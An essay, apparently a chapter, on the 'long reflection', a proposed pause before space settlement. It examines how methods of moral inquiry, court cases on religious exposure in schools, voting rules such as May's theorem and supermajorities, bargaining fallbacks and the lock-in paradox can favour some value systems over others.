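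Suppose two members of the council disagree about whether a drug that makes people more empathetic would improve their moral judgement or cloud it. Both accept that good judgement requires knowing what other people feel, so they can test whether people who take the drug guess others' feelings more accurately. The result would narrow their disagreement, though it might not end it.

The method fails when no shared premise settles the dispute. The expansionist and the suffering-focused person may agree on how many stars there are, how much pain a settled galaxy would probably contain, and that pain is bad and happiness is pleasant. They disagree about whether creating new happy people can compensate for the pain of others. If both set aside their answers to that question, the remaining premises do not imply either answer.

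Larmore would then advise them to set the dispute aside. States do this constantly. For example, Catholics and Protestants who cannot agree about the Mass can still agree on a law against burning churches. But the long reflection is supposed to answer the questions that a liberal state sets aside. The council can use Larmore's method to choose rules for the interim, and perhaps to defend the probe ban, but not to decide what to do with the galaxy when the ban expires.

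Common ground also shrinks as more people join the conversation. If each of the six value systems had an independent 80 per cent chance of accepting a premise, all six would accept it only about a quarter of the time. Some people also have to retreat much further than others. An expansionist who sets aside one claim about population still has most of her moral beliefs to argue from, while a believer who derives every moral belief from scripture has hardly any left. He may reply that he doesn't want to continue the conversation on those terms, and Larmore's advice is only for people who want to continue.

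### The reading lessons in Hawkins County

In *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education*, Chief Judge Lively (1987) had to decide whether merely exposing children to other outlooks can burden their religion. In 1983 the public schools of Hawkins County, Tennessee, adopted a series of reading textbooks for the first eight grades. Teachers used them for "critical reading", in which pupils compare ideas and evaluate what they read. Vicki Frost, a self-described born-again Christian, found a story about telepathy in her daughter's sixth-grade reader, then spent more than 200 hours reviewing the series. She sorted what offended her into seventeen categories, including evolution, pacifism, magic and "futuristic supernaturalism", by which she meant teaching that man is God. At first some schools let children whose parents objected work from older books in the library or an office. In November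 the school board voted unanimously to end this, the schools suspended several children who refused to read the new books, and seven families sued.

They did not show that any teacher had made a child affirm or deny a religious belief. Frost said she could accept an occasional mention of role reversal or one-world government but objected to the repetition. She also said that if a lesson presented another religion or philosophy in depth, her children would have to be taught that it was wrong.

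A trial judge ordered the schools to excuse the children from reading classes and awarded the families $51,531, but the appeals court reversed his decision. Lively held that the government burdens religion when it compels people to affirm or deny a belief, or to act against their faith, and that requiring children to read and discuss these books did neither. He thought schools could teach a civil tolerance, which asks people only to live and let live, but could not require a child to believe that all religions are different roads to God.

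The other two judges agreed with the result. Judge Kennedy accepted Lively's reasoning and added that, even if the lessons burdened the families' religion, the state's interest in teaching children to form their own judgements on controversial subjects would justify the burden. The parents opposed this teaching because they did not want their children to form their own judgements where the Bible supplied the answer. Judge Boggs thought the law allowed the board to set its curriculum, but he rejected Lively's line between exposure and conduct. Until the 1960s the Catholic Church kept a list of prohibited books, and reading one was a mortal sin, so a school that made a Catholic pupil read one would surely have been making him do something his religion forbade. Boggs also complained that the board wanted to compel critical reading but seemed unable to define it and unwilling to test for it.

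The legal scholar Nomi Stolzenberg took the title of her 1993 article on the case, "He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out", from a poem that Boggs had quoted. She argues that exposure is not neutral, however fair the teacher is. A class that reads about and discusses several religions side by side treats them all as opinions that a student may adopt or reject. A family like Frost's does not regard the Bible as an opinion, so a child who learns to see it as one has already changed, even if she still agrees with every word. Stolzenberg thinks this kind of schooling gradually assimilates children into a culture in which individuals choose their beliefs. She presents this as a paradox for liberals, who want to tolerate traditions that reject that attitude. *Liberal indoctrination and the problem of community* (*Synthese*, 1997) supports liberal education, but likewise argues that critical exposure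 indoctrinates students into a particular style of forming beliefs, and that defining "indoctrination" carefully will not remove the problem.

Stephen Macedo, a political theorist, defended the schools in "Liberal Civic Education and Religious Fundamentalism" (1995). He grants that such lessons have unequal effects but denies that this makes them unfair. No political order leaves every way of life equally easy to pass on, and a democracy needs citizens who can respect people of other faiths and settle common questions with reasons others can accept. The schools teach children about the neighbours they will share a country with, and they take no position on whether Frost's faith is true. Macedo thinks officials may sometimes be wise to exempt families like hers, but he does not think they have a right to exemption.

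American law has since moved towards the parents' side. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that, while their case continued, parents in Maryland could withdraw their children from lessons that used storybooks with gay and transgender characters. The majority thought these lessons went beyond exposure, because the books presented some values as worth celebrating and others as worth rejecting, and the board had encouraged teachers to reprimand pupils who disagreed. But it added that the test is whether a lesson substantially interferes with a child's religious development, and that whether the lesson counts as exposure is not "the touchstone". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Free Exercise of Religion at School* (2025), Justice Sotomayor objected in her dissent that this test has no meaningful limits and could expose lessons on women's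 rights or eating meat to legal challenge.

### Believers in the long reflection

Macedo's defence works for a state because a state needs only civil tolerance. The council needs more. It has to find out what is valuable and shape the future accordingly, so it cannot stay silent about whether a religion is true. A believer who takes part has to present revelation as a hypothesis, listen to objections, and accept that the inquiry may decide against it. Stolzenberg describes the same attitude to belief, but here people would be taught it for 10,000 years. Even a small influence would matter over that time. A doctrine that lost 1 per cent of its share of the population in each generation would have less than 2 per cent of its original share after 400 generations.

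The council could excuse believers from the inquiry. Lively pointed out that the Tennessee families could choose church schools or teach their children at home, and in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. But people who leave the long reflection would still have to live with its recommendations. The exemption would protect their faith but take away their influence over the inquiry. In *Mahmoud*, the majority held that the state could not answer the parents by pointing to private schools and home schooling, because it may not make a public benefit depend on accepting a burden on one's religion. Believers could likewise argue that having a voice in the future of humanity should not depend on accepting such a burden.

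Open argument is not neutral between all value systems. It suits everyone who regards moral beliefs as provisional, including many expansionists, preservationists and suffering-focused people, who can all hope their views will win the argument. People who think it a betrayal to treat their beliefs as provisional have reason to reject it. Procedural neutrality is a weaker standard that permits appeals to shared values such as impartiality, but even by that standard the council can defend open argument only to the first group.

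### Honest procedures that lead to different values

People who are willing to revise their views may still disagree about how to do it. Some philosophers hold that a person should value whatever she would value after ideal reflection, with all the facts and no errors of reasoning. Ord similarly falls back on whatever answer people would converge on under an ideal process. In "On the Limits of Idealized Values" (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks which process counts as ideal. On the view he examines, there are no independent moral facts, and the process itself makes its results correct. We therefore cannot choose a process by checking whether it gets the right answers.

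Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do this to her too. It is unclear whether ideal reflection includes reading it, since she may call the change brainwashing now but would call it insight afterward. He also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that compute something his present self cannot understand. This other self says it is a bit like happiness, and that creating a world of frolicking puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith cannot tell whether this other self has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

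More information may not settle which values to adopt, because people can draw different values from the same facts, and the order in which they learn those facts may matter. Many people do not now endorse any one process of reflection, and those who do may be mistaken. If they look for the process they would endorse after reflecting, they must first choose a kind of reflection, which is the problem they were trying to solve. Their approval of a process after going through it is not enough, since successful brainwashing would pass that test. Standards borrowed from science do not solve the problem either. Scientists may prefer simple theories because the truth in their field is often simple, but this gives us no reason to prefer simple values if there is no moral truth to find.

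The order of experiences threatens the neutrality of the reflection even if everybody is honest. Suppose the council wants each participant to spend one year caring for hospital patients in severe pain and another in a thriving new town full of happy children. Suppose also that 60 per cent of those who begin in the hospital become suffering-focused, while 60 per cent of those who begin in the town become expansionists. Everyone has the same two experiences, but the council can determine which view gets a majority by choosing where participants start. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how large such effects would be. The council could remove this influence by assigning the order by lot, but somebody would still have to decide which experiences to include, such as whether participants should also spend a year in prayer.

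Carlsmith allows that reflection may still be useful, because many procedures might lead to roughly the same place, or at least agree in ruling some things out. For example, he doubts that many of his plausible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible. Beyond that, he thinks people have to choose whom to defer to, and no procedure can make that choice for them. In a comment on the essay, Lukas Gloor pointed out that how much people stand to gain from reflection depends on how unsure they already are. Someone with hardly any firm values has little to lose by following an open-ended procedure, but someone with solid convictions might give up something worth fighting for in exchange for a result that a different timetable would have reversed.

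### Whether people reason better without competition

The long reflection would also change the conditions under which people argue, because it would pause competition. In *Decoupling Deliberation from Competition*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021) worries that competition pushes people towards whatever beliefs help them win, whether in war, business or politics. A pause might prevent this, but Christiano thinks it would be very hard to achieve, because even economic development that could put someone ahead later would have to stop. He would prefer people to let trustworthy AI systems compete on their behalf while they deliberate at their own pace. If the systems kept them safe, competition would have little influence on their conclusions.

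He does not claim that this would be neutral. Limits on advertising would hurt people with a lot of money to spend on it, and limits on shouting would hurt those whose positions sound best when shouted. People who simply want something to spread from Earth across the universe benefit when competition shapes values. It is also impossible to fully separate learning from manipulation, because the conversations in which people learn from each other also let them manipulate each other.

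Christiano also sees a danger in guaranteeing a community a share of resources however badly it reasons. A community that reasons badly normally loses ground to people with more accurate beliefs, but with a guaranteed share it may devote its resources to something that nobody really likes. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai suggested that this danger is much greater than Christiano supposed. He argued that modern habits of argument came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies wanted to avoid conquest or achieve the same living standards. Without such pressure, he thought, these habits might drift at random, as clothing fashions do, since people adopt beliefs partly to signal something about themselves.

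Dai thought that failures of deliberation could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that 10 per cent would be lost to failures that the wisest people now alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent to harder ones. He thought competition might halve the avoidable losses but would do little about the others. He saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently. Dai admitted that such evidence is hard to find, and pointed instead to what he considered a severe recent decline in public argument. Both men were guessing, and a few years of bad politics is weak evidence about what happens over 10,000 years.

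In 2022 a writer using the name Larks raised this worry about the long reflection itself. Tribes that deceive themselves too badly can no longer hunt, armies that misunderstand the world lose wars, and firms that misjudge their customers go bankrupt. Larks fears that without such checks, the ideas that spread will be the ones that are fun to believe, signal something desirable, or stigmatise people who reject them. Japan shut itself off from most of the world for over two centuries, and Larks knows of no great advance that came from it. Without economic growth, one person can get richer only if another gets poorer, so people may use moral arguments mainly to claim a larger share. MacAskill hoped that migration would give some evidence about which societies are better, but Larks replies that a society can attract migrants by living off its neighbours. MacAskill also wants to prevent any culture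 from growing strong enough to conquer the others, which might require limiting the population of the most attractive countries.

Larks assumes a harsh version of the proposal, with little or no growth, and acknowledges that its supporters may not intend this. A council that banned only self-replicating probes would leave most of these checks in place. The examples also show people losing out in competition because of factual mistakes rather than moral ones. Slaveholding empires won wars and grew rich for thousands of years. Larks anticipates this objection and answers that practical work trains habits of careful thought that people can then apply to ethics. That may be true, but skilled engineers have also worked for terrible governments.

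There may be no neutral amount of competition. A highly competitive world rewards societies that grow, which helps values that favour growth. A quiet and secure world may help preservationists, and may hurt the suffering-focused view for a reason Gloor raised in reply to Larks: many committed altruists acquire their values in response to some urgent problem. If reflection begins only when the world is safe and comfortable, fewer people will have that experience, and people may form different values as a result. Gloor does not say whether this would be better or worse, but a council that sets the conditions of the inquiry also influences which values people bring to it.

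### Whether the different routes converge

If every sensible procedure led to the same values, most of these difficulties would be harmless, and it would not matter much who wrote the timetable. Almost every government now condemns slavery, and people sometimes cite its abolition as evidence that moral views converge. But this agreement is not evidence of what societies would have concluded if they had reflected separately, because they trade with one another, have copied one another's laws, and have lived under the influence of a few powerful states.

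In "Convergence and Compromise" (2025), an essay about whether a future society would aim for what is best, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that most people, even under fairly good conditions, would come to hold the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. If there are moral facts, the truth might be so strange or demanding that people who recognised it would still not want to follow it. If there are none, people who start from different values may have no reason to converge. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade between people who still disagree, as long as nobody gets their way through threats. Two people can agree to a trade without regarding the same arguments as better, so relying on trade gives up some of what MacAskill's condition promised.

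Agreement at the end of a single inquiry would also be weak evidence that the inquiry was fair. People who go through the same schools and read the same books in the same order may well agree, and may stop changing their minds, whatever the truth is. The evidence would be stronger if expansionists, preservationists and believers each designed and ran their own inquiry separately and reached the same conclusion, and stronger still if some of them had hoped for a different one. The council could arrange this, but it would have to keep the groups apart for a long time, and they might distrust each other by the time they compared results.

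### When a method's preference is a bias

A value system can lose under a method of reflection without being treated unfairly. If a doctrine rests on a historical claim that documents show to be false, its followers cannot fairly complain that historians are biased against them. Hardly anyone would want a method that gave true and false views equal chances, because it would be no better than tossing a coin.

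What would be unfair is a method that makes it harder for one view to win when that view is correct. Suppose an inquiry must choose between expansion and preservation, and one of them is right. We can compare two probabilities:

P(it chooses expansion | expansion is right) and P(it chooses preservation | preservation is right)

An inquiry is impartial between expansion and preservation if each has the same chance of being chosen when it is right. Suppose the participants must express every value as a number of good lives. They might choose expansion 90 per cent of the time when expansion is right, but preservation only 50 per cent of the time when preservation is right. The inquiry would be biased, but its result would still be evidence. Someone who began with even odds and knew about the bias should become 64 per cent confident in expansion if the participants chose it, and 83 per cent confident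 in preservation if they chose that.

Nobody can look up these probabilities. A manufacturer can check a thermometer in boiling water, but the council has no moral question that is similar enough to the disputed ones and whose answer everyone already accepts. It can still look for some biases indirectly. It could give judges two arguments with the same flaw, one for expansion and one against, and see whether they notice the flaw equally often. It could also ask them to rate evidence before they know which side it helps. These tests would catch judges who favour their own side, but they would not reveal a standard of good argument that was wrong from the start.

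Such a standard may put people with settled doctrines at a disadvantage. If God reveals the truth only to those who have faith, an inquiry that accepts only evidence open to everyone will miss it, and believers are right that their view could not have won even if it were true. Yet the council cannot solve this by accepting every revelation, because revelations contradict each other. A method that gave equal authority to all standards of evidence would reach no conclusions. An inquiry that has to decide something therefore cannot coherently aim to be impartial between methods, though it can aim to be impartial between views that accept the same kinds of evidence.

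This defence of a method's preferences also assumes that one of the competing value systems can be correct. MacAskill is sympathetic to that assumption, but many philosophers reject it. If they are right, the council cannot tell the losers that the inquiry discovered something they had missed. It would have to defend the method as a fair way to settle a disagreement, as people defend elections, and the losers could reasonably ask why the result of such a procedure should bind everyone forever.

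## When to stop, and who may end the interim

MacAskill expects that people will never become certain of the answer. If he is right, they need a rule for how much agreement is enough to end the inquiry and whose agreement counts.

Suppose the council has a hundred delegates, who must choose whether to continue the interim or stop it. Continuing keeps the probe ban and the other interim rules in force, while stopping lifts them and lets anyone launch a probe. Stopping is permanent in practice because nobody can call the probes back, whereas delegates who vote to continue can change their minds later.

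### May's theorem

The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that when a group chooses between two options, only one voting rule meets all of these conditions:

- The rule is decisive. It gives exactly one result for every possible set of votes, though the result may be a tie.
- It treats voters equally. If two delegates swap votes, the result stays the same, so only the number of votes on each side matters.
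- It is neutral between the options. If every delegate reverses her vote, the result reverses too.
- It is positively responsive. If the options are tied and one delegate moves towards stopping, stopping wins, and further votes for stopping cannot make it lose.

The one rule is simple majority, under which the option with more votes wins and equal numbers produce a tie. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets out the proof, which is short. Write 1 for a vote to stop, −1 for a vote to continue and 0 for an abstention, and let f be the rule that turns the delegates' votes D₁ to Dₙ into a result. The third condition is then

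f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ)

Suppose the delegates split 50–50 and stopping wins. If they all reverse their votes, continuing must win. But there are still 50 votes on each side, and only the numbers matter, so stopping must also win. This contradiction means an even split has to be a tie. By the fourth condition, stopping wins if one more delegate supports it, and it also wins with any larger majority. The same reasoning applies to continuing.

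May's "neutral" refers to the two options on the ballot, not to the voters' value systems. But expansionists will mostly want to end the interim and preservationists will mostly want to continue it, so a rule that favours one option will usually also favour one of these groups.

### Sixty votes out of a hundred

Many people would want more than a bare majority for such an important decision. Suppose the council requires two thirds, and 60 of the 100 delegates vote to stop. They need 67, so the interim continues, although only 40 delegates want it to. If all the delegates reversed their votes, the interim would still continue. The rule therefore fails May's third condition, and Hansen uses a two-thirds rule as his example of one that fails only that condition. It takes 67 delegates to end the interim but only 34 to prolong it. With a threshold of 90 per cent, 11 delegates could prolong it.

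Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, agree that ordinary supermajority rules have "a powerful conservative bias", but do not think this is always a fault. A criminal court favours acquittal on purpose, because most people think it should be hard to overcome the presumption of innocence. A civil court has no such reason to favour either side, so it decides on the balance of probabilities. A supermajority rule is arbitrary unless someone can justify both the default and the strength of the bias towards it.

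The council has an obvious justification, since it can correct a mistaken decision to continue but not a mistaken decision to stop. To see how strong a bias this supports, suppose another century of inquiry would show for certain whether stopping is right. Let L be the loss from stopping wrongly and d the loss from a century of unnecessary delay. If p is the probability that stopping is right, the council should stop now only if

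p × d > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (L + d)

For an expansionist who values the best future at 100, stopping wrongly might lose 50 of that value, while a century's delay loses about 0.000002. She should want to be more than 99.9999 per cent sure before stopping. But someone with the present-people view may face death within the century unless the council stops and releases the treatments for ageing. If he values what he would lose by waiting at 100, and also puts the loss from a wrong stop at 50, he should want to stop as soon as p is above one third. The irreversibility of stopping gives him no reason to favour continuing, because his death is irreversible too.

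Even delegates who agreed on the required level of confidence could not easily turn it into a number of votes. Goodin and List discuss a model from the eighteenth-century mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, which treats each vote as independent evidence about the right answer. Suppose both answers seem equally likely before the vote. If each delegate has a 51 per cent chance of being right, a 60–40 vote to stop makes it about 69 per cent likely that stopping is right, and a 67–33 vote makes it about 80 per cent likely. If each has a 60 per cent chance, the 60–40 vote makes it more than 99.9 per cent likely. Nobody knows how reliable the delegates are about such questions, and their votes would hardly be independent after centuries of shared schools and debates.

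Goodin and List also describe a symmetrical rule, which would require 67 votes for either option. This would treat both options alike, but a 60–40 vote would decide nothing. They prove that no rule can give a minority a veto, treat both options alike, and avoid deadlock whenever one option has more votes than the other, though a rule can do any two of these. The ban stays in force while the council is deadlocked, so the symmetrical rule also favours continuing unless deadlock leads to some third result.

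A third result is sometimes possible. In Goodin and List's example, a state approves a mild drug if it is 90 per cent certain that the drug works, bans it if it is 90 per cent certain that the drug does more harm than good, and otherwise lets shops sell it without official approval. A deadlocked council could similarly allow only probes that people can call back, although this compromise would still suit expansionists better than preservationists.

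In *Political Equality* (1990), the philosopher Thomas Christiano considers the objection that a bias towards an option is not unfair to any person. On this view, everyone faces the same difficulty in changing things under a two-thirds rule, and some people just happen to like things as they are. Christiano replies that people also take part in politics by proposing changes, and the rule puts those who do so at a disadvantage. His reply is especially strong for the long reflection, where the council knows from the start which groups will want change and which will want delay.

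### Five people in a railway carriage

A supermajority rule favours the default, and a unanimity rule favours it completely. In an example from the political philosopher Brian Barry's *Political Argument* (1965), which Thomas Christiano retells, five people sharing a railway carriage must decide whether to allow smoking for everyone or for no one. Some smoke, and some would prefer that nobody did. Under majority rule, three votes settle the matter either way.

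Now suppose the passengers require unanimity. The result depends on which rule applies when they fail to agree. If smoking is allowed until everyone agrees to forbid it, a single smoker can defeat the other four, and if it is forbidden until everyone agrees to allow it, a single objector can do the same. The passengers might try to be fair by requiring unanimity for both policies, but if they disagreed they could adopt neither, and in the meantime either someone would smoke or nobody would.

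*The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), by the political scientist Douglas Rae, gives a general account of this problem. Rae criticizes, among others, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. They argue in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962, chapter "The Rule of Unanimity") that if reaching decisions took no time or effort, a rational person would always want a group to get everyone's consent before it acted, because nobody could then use the group's power to make her worse off. Rae answers that people are also subject to the policies a group already has, and to what others do when the group does nothing. If every outcome needed unanimous support, he says, people might have "refused to change policy and refused to keep it the same". He concludes that it is logically impossible to give everyone a right of consent. In practice, a requirement of consent protects whoever already has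 what they want. In Rae's example, it would let him keep his twenty-seventh fur coat while your child was sick and hungry.

If ending the long reflection required unanimity, any one preservationist could veto settlement, and if continuing it required unanimity, any one expansionist could end it. Neither rule rests on everyone's consent, because either way the people who lose the vote must live with a policy they reject.

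People can also disagree about how to decide. Times Higher Education reported that philosophers at Birkbeck College in London spent two years working out how to settle whether their common room should be non-smoking. They voted against the change by 25 to 23, then discovered that they had been answering different questions. Some had voted for what they wanted, some for what they thought was good for everyone, and some for what they thought the majority wanted. If smoking continued during those two years, the smokers got their way in the meantime. A council that put off choosing a stopping rule until the first dispute about stopping would likewise favour continuing.

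### Who gets a vote

May's theorem assumes a fixed list of voters. But if the interim lasts 10,000 years, the delegates who end it will represent people born hundreds of generations after those who agreed to it, and the generations after them will live with the result without having voted on it.

One response is to give more votes to people with more at stake. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, discusses such a proposal from Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, which might give women more say than men over a decision that affects women more. This would violate May's condition of equality between voters by design. It works best when people can agree about who has the most at stake, and here they cannot. Expansionists might claim billions of votes on behalf of people who could live in other galaxies, while someone who holds the present-people view would deny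 that those possible people have anything to lose.

People may also be able to stop the interim without winning a vote. Rae describes groups in which, if one member leaves, the others get no benefit. An alliance between roughly equal countries can be like this. Each member of such a group can enforce a unanimity rule by threatening to leave, even if the constitution doesn't include one. States usually avoid this, partly because they can repress people who break the rules, tolerate a few of them, or replace them. A council can do the same with a person who refuses to pay for the inquiry, but it cannot tolerate even one person who launches a self-replicating probe. Unless it can prevent launches, everyone able to make one has a veto over continuing the interim, whatever the voting rule.

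### Votes that recur

The simplest way to avoid the bias of a supermajority is to let a simple majority end the interim. A single vote under this rule would meet all of May's conditions. But if the delegates vote to continue, they or their successors will presumably vote again, whereas a vote to stop is final.

Suppose the council votes every year on whether to end the interim, and each year there is an independent 2 per cent chance that a majority favours stopping. The chance that the interim ends within a century is then about 87 per cent (1 − 0.98^100), even though each vote has a 98 per cent chance of going against stopping. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody knows how often such a majority would form.

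The series of votes fails the condition that each single vote meets. If stopping would win one of the next hundred annual votes and continuing would win the other 99, the interim ends. If every delegate reversed every vote, stopping would win 99 of them, and the interim would still end. Continuing needs a majority every year, so a simple majority rule used repeatedly resembles a unanimity rule in which the years are the voters.

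This result depends heavily on the assumption that the votes are independent. If the same people kept the same opinions all century, a hundred votes would be little different from one. If opinion changed only once every 25 years, there would be four independent chances instead of a hundred, and the probability of stopping within the century would be about 8 per cent. But over 10,000 years, even with only one vote per century and the same 2 per cent chance each time, the probability that the interim ends early is again about 87 per cent.

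The council might try to balance the bias of repeated votes against the bias of a supermajority, but a threshold can give stopping and continuing equal chances only over a particular period, and expansionists and preservationists would want different periods. Suppose a higher threshold reduced the annual chance of stopping from 2 per cent to 0.7 per cent. The interim would then have an even chance of lasting a century, which might seem fair, but less than one chance in a thousand of lasting a millennium.

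A lottery does not help either. Saunders describes lottery voting, in which everyone votes and the group follows one vote drawn at random. Each voter has an equal chance of deciding the result, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Saunders thinks this may sometimes be fairer than majority rule to a permanent minority, who would otherwise never win. But if just two of the hundred delegates always wanted to stop, an annual lottery would give them a 2 per cent chance each year and an 87 per cent chance of ending the interim within a century, against the wishes of the other 98. This calculation does not need to assume that the years are independent, because each year has its own draw.

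### More than one way to stop

So far, stopping has meant that anyone may launch a probe. But preservationists may also want to stop if they can end the inquiry with a permanent ban. Suppose 30 delegates want to allow settlement, 25 want a permanent ban, and 45 want to continue. Each of the first two groups would rather continue than see the other get its way. If the ballot offers only "continue" or "stop", and both groups expect to win the argument afterwards, stopping wins by 55 to 45. Yet a majority would prefer continuing to either outcome, by 70 to 30 over settlement and by 75 to 25 over a permanent ban.

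The council can prevent this by requiring that every motion to stop include a proposal for what happens next. It then has three options, and May's theorem no longer guarantees a winner. Suppose three groups of about equal size rank the options as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious expansionists | Settle | Continue | Permanent ban |
| Cautious preservationists | Continue | Permanent ban | Settle |
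| People who are tired of waiting | Permanent ban | Settle | Continue |

One majority of delegates prefers settlement to continuing the interim, a second prefers continuing it to a permanent ban, and a third prefers a permanent ban to settlement. Whichever option the council picks, most delegates would prefer another.

Thomas Christiano explains that when a group with such preferences compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the option that enters last always wins. If the delegates first compare settlement with a permanent ban, the ban wins and then loses to continuing the interim. If they first compare settlement with continuing, settlement wins and then loses to the ban. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore decide the result without changing any votes. Christiano adds that legislative committees often bring in the status quo last, which in this case would prolong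 the interim.

### Four rules for ending the interim

Voting rules determine who can end the interim but not when they should. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, found no real discussion of how to divide the future between people with different preferences, or how to combine those preferences. Longtermists who have considered when to stop mention four rules: set a time limit, continue while people are still changing their minds, answer certain questions before stopping, and agree in advance on a fallback in case people never agree. A council could also combine these rules.

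A time limit helps expansionists most, because their main fear is that the ban will become permanent. A short limit also helps people with the present-people view, who might live to see the ban end. It harms preservationists, who gain from every extension. It may also harm suffering-focused people, since settlement could begin before anyone knows how to prevent the worst outcomes. People with the easily satisfied view need little from the wait, but they would want their one planet guaranteed before the deadline. People with a settled doctrine can ignore the arguments and wait for the deadline, which suits them if they expect to be strong then.

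A deadline also reverses the default. If the interim ends after 1,000 years unless two thirds of the delegates extend it, 34 delegates can end it by refusing. Nobody can know in advance how long the inquiry will take, so there will probably be reason to ask for more time. The council must therefore decide at the start how many votes an extension requires, which is the same choice between thresholds as before.

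The second rule is more flexible, because the interim would continue only as long as new evidence and arguments still changed people's minds. Like any rule that keeps options open, it helps people who are unsure of their values more than those with settled doctrines, and it can be disastrous for people who hold the present-people view. Preservationists gain if minds keep changing, and they could pretend to have doubts in order to prolong the interim, while expansionists could hide their doubts to end it sooner.

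It is also unclear what the council should measure. Suppose that in one decade 5 per cent of people move from expansion to preservation and another 5 per cent move the other way, so that one person in ten has changed sides but the totals are the same. The council should continue if it counts everyone who changes sides, but may stop if it looks only at the totals. If it counts every change, it might never be able to stop, because each new generation has to form its own opinions. If it looks only at the totals, they could be steady because the arguments have run out or because people have become afraid to disagree, and the council could stop in either case.

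The third rule requires answers to key questions, such as how the universe will develop and which beings are conscious, before anyone acts. Suffering-focused people have the most to gain, because people who don't understand consciousness could unknowingly build computers that suffer and fill a galaxy with misery. Expansionists could use better cosmology to work out how much they lose by waiting and how much they could eventually reach. People with the easily satisfied view also gain if the answers help them protect a civilisation they care about. The questions may be irrelevant to someone with a settled doctrine, and people with the present-people view may die before scientists answer them.

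If the interim ends when a list of questions has been answered, whoever writes the list has a great deal of power. If a preservationist adds the question of whether an empty galaxy has value in itself, the interim may never end, because no experiment could settle that question. An expansionist would prefer a list of questions in physics. Even with a fair list, someone has to declare that each question has been answered, and if the delegates do this by vote, they must again choose a threshold.

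### How a fallback shapes the bargain

The fourth rule is for the possibility that people may never agree. Before the interim begins, everyone would approve a fallback procedure to use if the inquiry fails, such as dividing resources between the groups or giving control to whichever coalition wins an election. This protects against an endless interim, but it also affects any agreement people reach, even if they never use the fallback.

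Suppose two groups are negotiating over 100 units of resources, and each group's satisfaction is proportional to how much it gets. If they fail to agree, they receive fallbacks of a and b. A standard prediction comes from the mathematician John Nash, who proposed in 1950 that bargainers would choose the division x and y that maximises

(x − a) × (y − b), where x + y = 100

Each group then gets its fallback plus half of what is left over. With fallbacks of 20 and 20, 60 units are left over, so each group gets 20 + 30 = 50. With fallbacks of 40 and 10, 50 units are left over, so the groups get 65 and 35. Both groups still gain by agreeing in the second case, because their fallbacks add up to less than the total, but the first group gets almost twice as much as the second without having made a better argument.

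This gives people a reason to fight over the fallback before the inquiry starts. They can also gain by damaging the other side's fallback. If the first group keeps its 20 units but can reduce the other's fallback from 20 to nothing, the division changes from 50–50 to 60–40 in its favor. Suffering-focused people, who already have special reason to fear threats, would be especially vulnerable to this tactic.

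The choice of fallback also favours some value systems. If the ban continues until there is an agreement, preservationists get nearly everything they want without one, so they can demand large concessions for any compromise. If the ban ends, expansionists have that advantage. An equal division of the galaxies gives people with the easily satisfied view far more than they need. Preservationists would get some protected regions, but they may regard the settlement of the rest as a catastrophe. Suffering-focused people would have no control over what happened in other people's galaxies. An election favours large groups and those that can easily form coalitions, and the winners might give nothing to a small group with a settled doctrine.

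Nash's calculation with proportional satisfaction describes expansionists quite well, since they care about how many resources they receive. It does not describe a preservationist who thinks one probe ruins everything, or a person who is content with a single planet. The council could use a more complicated version, but it would first need to decide how to represent each value system as a number. It would have to settle this at the beginning, when by its own account people know least about what is valuable. Their ignorance may help a little, because a group that does not know whether it will be strong or weak in 5,000 years has some reason to accept an even-handed fallback, though groups that already know what they want from space have less.

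### The lock-in paradox

Whatever stopping rule people choose, they have to protect it from those who would prefer another. Suppose the council requires a two-thirds majority to stop but allows a simple majority to amend its rules. Then 60 delegates who want to stop can lower the threshold to one half and then end the interim, so the two-thirds rule protects nobody. If the council also requires two thirds for amendments, the 34 delegates who can prolong the interim can also block any change to the rule that lets them prolong it.

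In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill calls the general problem the lock-in paradox. To prevent one set of values from taking over permanently, a society may need to make some of its institutions and ideas permanent. He suggests these might include free speech, fairly free migration, and rules that stop any one culture from conquering the others. The problem resembles the older paradox of tolerance, in which a tolerant society may have to refuse to tolerate people who would destroy it.

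A society can consistently lock in a few rules so that other things can change. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, and German voters can still change their government and most of their laws. A council could similarly protect free speech and the ban on irreversible launches while leaving people free to argue for any future they like. But the locked-in rules may still favour someone. A believer who wants to ban blasphemy could not do so for 10,000 years, and an expansionist would have to accept a stopping rule that her distant ancestors wrote.

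MacAskill's viatopia has the same problem. In his essay for Forethought, he asks for open options but also for structures that "cannot be easily overturned". The word "easily" implies that people could still replace the structures with enough effort. But a structure that 51 out of a hundred delegates can replace may not last, and if replacing it takes 90, any 11 can keep it in place. MacAskill's two conditions are compatible only if some level of difficulty between these extremes is acceptable, and preservationists will want a higher level than expansionists will.

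Avoiding a single moment of stopping would reduce the problem. Aldred quotes the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who doubts that reflection has to be a distinct phase and suggests it could go on into the deep future, with people taking up new and perhaps local questions as they arise. A council might then open a hundred stars to settlement, study the results for a thousand years, and decide whether to open more. Each decision would risk less than lifting the whole ban at once. But if nobody can close a region after people have settled it, each vote can only open more stars or leave the number unchanged. Over enough votes, even a cautious council is likely to open most of them, so this arrangement favours expansionists in the long run.

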